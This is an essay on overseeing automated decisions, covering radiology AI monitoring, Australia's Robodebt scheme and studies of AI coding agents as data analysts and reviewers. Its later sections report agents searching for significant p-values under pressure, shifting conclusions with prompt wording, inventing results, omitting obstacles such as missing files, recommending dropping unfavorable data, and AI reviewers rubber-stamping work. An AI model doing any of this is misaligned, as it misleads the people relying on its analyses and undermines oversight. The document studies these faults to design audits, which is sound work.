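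It can't tell from how often they agree with the software either. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) had eight people at two British hospital trusts review the output of chest X-ray software. Each reviewed 180 images in ten sessions over three months, and could either accept or reject the software's findings as a whole. At one trust the acceptance rate stayed at about 70%. At the other, the rate estimated by the fitted model rose from 71% in the first session to 83% in the last (p = 0.02).

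The abstract says this suggests "evolving automation bias". Luis and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they note that they had no true answers for the images, so the readers may simply have learned that the software was usually right. The evidence for any change is also weak. At the second trust, one reader became more inclined to accept the output and another less inclined, but neither crossed the limit set for a real shift. The statistical model allowed readers to start at different levels but assumed that they all changed at the same rate, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Readers at the second trust did the reviews alongside their hospital duties, while those at the first had dedicated sessions, so workload could explain a difference between the trusts. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

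Luis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dratsch and others in which AI recommendations influenced how radiologists read images. Some influence is expected, since that is the purpose of the recommendations. A hospital needs to know how many of the software's errors its own reviewers let through.

The hospital can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting outputs it knows are wrong among the real ones, with a safeguard to keep them out of patients' records. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch an upside-down X-ray may still miss a faint shadow. In an audit, the hospital can also have the reader record an answer before seeing the software's. This takes longer and would defeat the purpose of software meant to help the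 reader, but an audit needs only a few hundred such readings.

Reviewers also need evidence that the software didn't have. If they see only the method's input data, they can check whether the method followed its rules but may be unable to tell that the rules are wrong. An Australian scheme for collecting welfare debts failed partly for this reason.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an averaging rule to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The department compared the income recipients had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the department divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. By law, however, a person's benefit depended on what they actually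 earned in each fortnight.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and that a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $200. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other half. She declares everything correctly, and her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
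|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | not claimed | $100 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The rule gives her a debt of 13 × $400, or $5,200, when she owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $5,720. If her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the averaging would have put $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest, so she would have had no debt.

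Averaging can also err in a recipient's favor. Someone who earns $0 and $400 in alternate fortnights should lose $100 of benefit every second fortnight, but if their income is averaged to $200 a fortnight, they lose nothing. These errors didn't offset the others, because the department sent a demand only when the rule produced a debt.

Irregular earnings were common among the people the rule was applied to, partly because of government policy. Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report on the scheme.

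For years before Robodebt, the department had compared the same two sets of records and treated any difference as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific pay details. Under Robodebt, according to the overview of a 2023 Royal Commission (a public inquiry), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the recipient had to disprove the employer's figure, usually online, for work done as long as five years before, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months.

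The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken the old teams 43 years. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as its staff used to review in a year. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

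Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Many of the rest had moved house or stopped checking an old online account. By January 27, 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, puts the debts at $1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people.

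The Commission found that nobody had properly evaluated the trials before the full launch. A small audit could have exposed the problem. Even if only one debt in 20 had been wrong, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 15 wrong ones. A sample that size is 1.5% of the notices sent in a single week. But the auditors would have needed the actual pay for each fortnight, because if they had only checked the software's division, they would have approved nearly every debt.

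This is why the old reviews differed from a final sign-off. The officers collected new evidence before the department decided whether a debt existed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* lists the change to this process first among the differences that automation made. The department had changed how it found facts and the quality of information on which it was prepared to decide.

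### Warnings that stopped nothing

People noticed the fault before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, two ministers were sent a memo saying that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required.

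More warnings followed once the notices went out. In December 2016 newspapers reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations, wrote to the minister to explain the error. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't cite them. In August 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was not permissible, but the department that had requested it never had it finalized. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone only in November 2019, after two court cases and an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser.

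The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reviewed the scheme. He criticized its usability and transparency and said that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems (*Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system*, 2017). But after examining the system's rules, he also concluded that it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

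Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can point to the reviewer even if the reviewer can't catch the errors. Robodebt supports his argument, although the reviewer there was an institution rather than an individual. One reply is that Robodebt did most of its damage by removing people from the process, so a requirement to keep them would have helped. I think that is true of the old case officers, who could ask an employer for payslips, but not of a clerk who has only a screen of averaged incomes and an "approve" button. Human review is worth requiring only if the rule specifies what the reviewer can find out and someone measures how many errors the reviewer misses.

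Robodebt's reviewers mostly had no way to turn a correct finding about one debt into a decision about the whole scheme. Tribunal members could cancel the individual debts they reviewed but could not suspend the income averaging, and the officials who could suspend it had promised savings that depended on it.

Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, has urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene in an AI tool's use before they adopt it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into overriding the device on the spot, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. Different people can hold these powers. A nurse has to be able to override a single alert immediately. A doctor on call could suspend the alerts for a ward at night, since a fault might continue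 for weeks if only a committee that meets monthly could act. Restarting can wait for someone who has seen evidence that the repair works. A hospital with a tested fallback can more easily let junior staff suspend a system, because a mistaken suspension then does little harm.

Agreeing on a limit in advance also helps, since the people who run a system often explain away bad results. A hospital that tolerates an error rate of 1% could decide to suspend a program whenever an audit of 300 cases finds nine or more errors. Fewer than one audit in 200 would reach that limit if the true rate were 1%, but about 85% would if it were 4%.

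### What hospitals do now

Mayo Clinic began monitoring its 17 radiology programs in earnest in the spring of 2024. Before that, the team often learned of a failure when a radiologist reported that results were missing. Now the software sends technical staff daily emails about crashes and heavy memory use. Every week the team checks charts of how often each program ran and whether the scans have changed, and every year it reviews each program and asks its users for comments.

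The simplest of these measures, the number of runs, revealed two failures. In both cases the weekly count fell to zero, so an accuracy monitor would have had nothing to measure. A program that traces nerve fibers in the brain had stopped because technologists changed the description of a type of scan, and the routing software no longer recognized those scans. A program that outlines the prostate had stopped after a change in the technical systems around it, and the team retired it because another model already did the same job.

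How closely people check the output varies by program. For four programs, trained imaging specialists review the result before a clinician uses it. For four others, radiologists mark each result as accepted, rejected or in need of rework. Staff also look at the output of the remaining nine, but the system doesn't record a formal assessment, so errors are discovered mainly when somebody files a support ticket.

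Tickets are a form of triggered review, but they can hide a pattern. One of the programs, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing during 2024. Specialists filed tickets, but each failure looked like a separate problem. The annual review put the cases together and showed that most came from the large images with thin slices that a new type of CT scanner often produces. Specialists had the arteries ready in a median of 19 minutes when the program worked and 44 minutes when it failed. On the large images, the program often ran for more than an hour before it failed. The team no longer sends such images to the program and is developing a new model for them.

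Cook and colleagues do not describe any random sampling of outputs. This matters little where specialists correct every result, but for the nine programs without recorded verdicts, a plausible but wrong result could go unreported for a long time.

Few hospitals have published this much detail, and national figures come from surveys. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 81% of American hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and that 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks. Conteh and colleagues give the often-repeated figure that only 58.1% of hospitals in 2024 did any monitoring after deployment, and add that most of those hospitals had no continuous detection of drift.

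The 58% figure comes from Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, who analyzed a survey by the American Hospital Association. The survey asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive models staff had evaluated or monitored on local data. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the same kind of data, counts a hospital as monitoring only if it monitored most or all of its models. The 58% is the share of hospitals using predictive models that meet this definition. About another 20% monitored some or a few of their models, 18% did not know, and about 3% said they monitored none. The main text of Huang and colleagues' article reports no finding about drift detection.

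The correct reading is therefore less alarming than the one that gets repeated, but it isn't very reassuring. The hospitals reported on themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and a hospital that looked at a model once after installing it could count as monitoring it. Almost half of hospitals didn't answer the survey, and those tended to be smaller and more rural. Huang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for differences that the survey didn't record. Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals with predictive models also reported that several groups shared responsibility for evaluating the models, which is sensible but doesn't establish who could switch a model off.

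### What the rules require

American law regulates medical AI mainly before a hospital starts to use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices before they go on sale, and had authorized more than 1,451 with AI by the end of 2025. It also accepts plans in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to its software, which puts more weight on how a device performs over time. A separate federal rule requires disclosures about the predictive tools in certified health-records software. Conteh and colleagues found no single body with authority over a system from approval through use, and they list monitoring after deployment as one of four gaps in the rules.

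The FDA has begun to address that gap. On November 18, 2026, Schabacker announced that the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI. The contract concerns how to measure performance, so it doesn't by itself require hospitals to monitor anything.

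British regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each X-ray report, so the autonomous reports that Nash and colleagues discuss are illegal for now. The requirement makes somebody responsible for every image, but a signature doesn't show how many abnormalities the signer missed. A random audit would measure that for both radiologists and software. British data-protection law would also let patients opt out of fully automated reports, so hospitals would still need a way to have a person read the images.

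For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a separate duty from monitoring the system after it goes into use. The separation is useful because detecting a slow rise in the error rate requires tracking many cases, while correcting a mistake about one patient requires someone to review that patient's case. Banks usually divide the work on quantitative models further, among the staff who use the model, a risk team that checks it, and internal auditors who check both groups.

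The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations to the Australian government, including that it consider a common legal framework for automated decisions. The Commission said agencies that automate should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a system to alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues. Such a system would address the department's practice of dealing with Robodebt appeals one at a time.

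Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice, has examined the reforms that followed. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he concludes that they protect individual rights better than before and may help with harm to whole groups, although this is untested. He thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

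## Using AI agents to run or check the analyses

Reviewers who gather their own evidence are expensive, and AI agents can now do some of their work. An agent is a language model that can write and run code, read the results and decide what to do next. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents. A production system could use an agent to analyze each dataset or to check analyses done by ordinary code.

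### A method that can change between runs

The tests described so far assume that the method is fixed. A script that recovers the right answer from a test dataset will do so again on the same data. An agent may not, because it chooses the analysis anew each time and chance affects its choices. In the notation of Gunsilius and colleagues, slightly simplified,

analysis = A(data, instructions, chance),

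where A stands for the model version with its tools and settings. If an organization changes the instructions or any part of A, it has a different method, and its old test results no longer apply.

Testing an agent also takes more runs. If the agent fails in 2% of its runs on a dataset, the tester needs 149 runs on that dataset for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Many runs on the same data

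Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and the same six questions. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Each estimated how fast some feature of trading in a large American fund had changed per year from 2015 to 2024. These are three of the six:

| Yearly change in | Median estimate | Width of the middle half of estimates | Choice that explains most of the variance |
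|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −6.2% | 0.4 points | Logarithms or raw values (88%) |
| Effect of a trade on the price | −10.3% | 10.3 points | How to measure the effect (62%) |
| Trading volume | +5.8% | 10.7 points | Dollars or shares (95%) |

Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right because share prices change. But a system that reported "volume" every month could switch from reporting growth to reporting decline because the agent had picked the other measure.

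The study was modeled on an earlier one in which 164 teams of human researchers answered similar questions and also disagreed widely. The agents tried a narrower range of methods. All 150 fitted a straight trend line, while 58% of the human teams had worked with relative changes. The agents' instructions may have favored a trend, however. Choices also differed by model, with 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 choosing one measure of market efficiency and all of those running Opus 4.6 choosing another.

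*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on a question that 73 human teams had already studied, whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running models from the first half of 2026, each analyzed the data 20 times. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. The confidence interval included zero for 77% of Claude Code's estimates, 61% of Codex's and 59% of the human teams'. Claude Code concluded in 2 of its 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex in 3 of 20. Of 72 human teams, 8 had reached the same conclusion.

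### The effect of wording

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to select, among defensible analyses, the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3. But Claude Code's estimates barely changed. The share that were negative and significant rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

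Under neutral wording, 10 of Claude Code's 20 conclusions cited a rule, chosen in advance, for what would count as support, such as requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Under the new wording, only 2 did. A production system can prevent this by using code to apply a fixed rule to the estimates.

Older models were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 2025 models 4,946 times on three datasets. Their prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging the agent to search for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset.

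Findings about AI agents can go out of date within months. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running Sonnet 4.6 opposing views on immigration, and the agents reached opposing results. The gap between their estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Sonnet 4.6 and found a similar effect, with an average gap of 4.5 standard errors. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gap was at most 0.4 standard errors and in the opposite direction.

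### Searching for significant results

The newer models still respond to other kinds of pressure. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job program with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The program had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" from each trial and counted how often the agents reported a p-value of 0.05 or less. GPT-6-Luna did so in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

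If the 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%, of trials. The lowest figure is therefore about what an agent would get by testing each measurement once and reporting the best result. GPT-6-Luna reached 98%, so it must also have varied the subgroups or the regression.

The false positives came from choosing an analysis and testing it on the same data, not from errors in the agents' code. In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs unchanged on new data that contained no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

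Since an agent can repeat its work, the bias is measurable. Gunsilius and colleagues draw many small random subsamples of the data and run the agent on each. Let p be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of reruns that choose the same analysis when its p-value on the subsample is p or lower, and a₀ the share that choose it otherwise. Then

corrected p = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

GPT-6-Luna's analysis of data from a well-known minimum-wage study gave p = 0.025. The model chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favorable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected p-value is 0.043. In the trials with no effect, a test based on this correction lowered the false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, but the test took 640 reruns per trial. At the roughly $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, that many reruns would cost about $1,075 per dataset.

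Sonnet 5.5 showed no such bias on the minimum-wage data. In one run it stated that it had declined to report the smallest of about 30 p-values. The same model had reported significant results in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behavior on one task is weak evidence of good behavior on another.

Similar searches occur in the workplace. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff with A/B tests. In some sessions, the agent recommended questionable steps such as removing days with unfavorable readings. Meta now audits completed sessions for such recommendations.

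### What an agent leaves out

A person who reads the work may notice what is missing. OpenAI found in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. If an agent compiles a weekly infection report from 40 hospitals and one hospital's file doesn't arrive, the report will look complete unless it mentions the missing file.

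A newer model may behave better overall and still have this fault. According to OpenAI, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That total can fall while one kind of omission becomes more common. The hospital group can test for omissions itself by removing a file in 100 trial runs and counting how many reports mention that it is missing. It can repeat the test for each new model version.

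It can also check several things without relying on the agent's report:

| Possible omission | Independent check |
|---|---|
| A file was missing or out of date | Compare the files that the code opened, and their dates, with a fixed list |
| The code dropped some records | Count the records before and after each step |
| No code produced a reported number | Rerun the saved code and compare every number |
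| A required check never ran | Look for that check's own output |
| The agent tried other analyses first | Save every model it fitted, in a log it can't edit |

The third check covers a fault that Bertran and colleagues saw in pilot runs. Some agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others repeated published findings from memory instead of analyzing the data. The log in the last row should contain the code itself. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit their fixed list of analysis choices.

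Meta builds such checks into its system, which can also write scheduled reports that nobody supervises. The agent chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code computes every number in the tables and figures. The software blocks a report if a section is empty or a table doesn't trace back to the output of an approved tool. But the agent loads detailed instructions only when it judges them relevant. If it doesn't load the right ones, it won't follow them, and no error appears.

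None of these checks can tell whether the agent chose a sensible analysis. Counting dollars or shares would pass them all.

### Agents as reviewers

Some organizations propose the reverse arrangement, in which ordinary code does the analysis and an agent takes the place of the missing expert. Agents can investigate alarms quickly. Meta's agent, for example, took ten minutes to trace an odd metric to double counting on days when experiment versions rotated. Daley and colleagues estimate that the question would have stayed open for a day without the agent.

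Agents can also find subtle faults in code. In a second project, Gao and Xiao had agents rerun ten published studies under many alternative choices, with one agent writing the code and another reviewing it. The reviewing agents found five faults serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. In one program, the reviewing agent caught an invalid shuffling procedure before any person looked. The procedure was labelled as a randomization test and would have produced plausible numbers. Nobody counted the faults that the reviewing agents missed, so their detection rate is unknown.

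*SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 221 tasks based on 54 social-science papers. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the results, reports that Codex detected 90% of the findings that could not be reproduced and was right about 62.1% of those that could. With a prompt that favored confirmation, the first figure fell to 60% and the second rose to 74.1%.

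Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are faulty, and every mistake about the other 950 counts as a false alarm. With neutral wording, the agent would catch 45 faulty results and raise 360 false alarms. With the confirming wording, it would catch 30 and raise 246. Only about 11% of its alarms would be correct either way, but it would miss 20 faulty results with the confirming wording instead of 5.

Agreement with human experts is another possible measure. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer and three people judge the same 40 analyses. The AI agreed with the human majority on 28 (70%). The majority approved 31, so a reviewer that approved everything would have agreed more often. If the AI rejected about the same share of these 40 as it did of all 160 in the study (14%), it caught only one or two of the nine that the majority rejected. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so their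 majority is an imperfect standard.

A reviewer's success also depends on what it sees. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor read the full record of each run. It rejected 53% to 57% of the runs whose prompts encouraged a search for support and 21% to 23% of the rest. These rejections reduced the effect of the prompts' wording but didn't remove it. Miao and colleagues' reviewer saw only a summary of the final analysis, and it passed analyses by agents with opposing views at similar rates. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 checked those verdicts. Each analysis may well have been defensible. The bias showed up only when Gunsilius and colleagues compared the agent's choices across reruns.

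An organization can at least control an AI reviewer's false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues start from runs known to have succeeded. They convert the reviewer's scores into a running measure of how likely a run is to fail, record the highest value each successful run reached, and set the alarm threshold near the top of those values. To be 95% sure that at most 5% of successful runs will set off the alarm, they need at least 59 successful runs to set the threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failing runs the alarm will catch, which will be very few if successful and failing runs get similar scores. Each new version of the agent or the reviewer requires a new set of successful runs.

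### Errors that analyst and reviewer share

Suppose an agent's analysis is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of errors of every kind. Then 2% of all analyses are wrong but approved. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, such as treating thousands of cells from a few donors as independent. The reviewer catches none of those and 80% of the others, so 6% of all analyses are wrong but approved (5% + 0.2 × 5%).

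| Reviewers | Wrong analyses that pass, no shared errors | Wrong analyses that pass, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2% | 6% |
| Two | 0.4% | 5.2% |

The second reviewer removes most of the remaining errors in the middle column and hardly any in the last column. The table also assumes that the two reviewers miss unshared errors independently.

None of these studies measured how often an analyst and a reviewer make the same error, but they do show that agents often make the same choices. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, and 34 of 35 Codex agents in a follow-up measured volume in shares. In the immigration study, the analyses by Claude Code and Codex were more similar to each other than to those of the human teams. Using a reviewer agent from another company may help, but it doesn't make the errors independent.

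Letting agents see each other's work makes their agreement even less informative. After other agents reviewed their work in writing, 42% of Gao and Xiao's agents changed their measure, but the estimates stayed as spread out as before. The agents then read the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute such changes to imitation. An AI reviewer, like a human one, should therefore form its own answer before seeing anyone else's, and ordinary code should do some of the checks.

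### Three ways to use an agent

For data that arrive in the same form every week, an agent is most useful for writing a method that people then freeze. They can test the code on known answers and at other sites, and it will behave the same way the next week. Gunsilius and colleagues' trials also suggest that frozen methods detect real effects more often than a test based on reruns. When the job program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the agents' frozen code detected an effect in 68% of new datasets, while the test based on reruns detected one in 50% of the original datasets. A test of employment chosen in advance did better, at 79%, partly because some agents had picked an outcome that the program didn't affect. A frozen method still needs monitoring, since the data can change after the tests.

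An agent that chooses the analysis afresh on each run can adapt to a dataset that no script anticipated, which suits exploratory work that somebody will read. In an unattended series, however, the results can change either because the world changed or because the agent chose a different analysis, and the organization has to retest the agent whenever the model or the instructions change. As a compromise, Meta lets the agent choose among fixed procedures. This removes some of the variation, but the agent's choice still needs testing.

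An agent that only reviews analyses can't alter the estimates, so its mistakes do less damage. A false alarm wastes somebody's time, and a missed fault leaves the organization no worse off than it would be without the agent, as long as the other checks continue. If a hospital stops its random audits because an agent approves nearly everything, it can no longer measure what the agent misses. The agent can decide which cases people look at first and suggest causes for alarms, but it shouldn't clear cases alone until planted errors and human audits have shown how many faults it misses.
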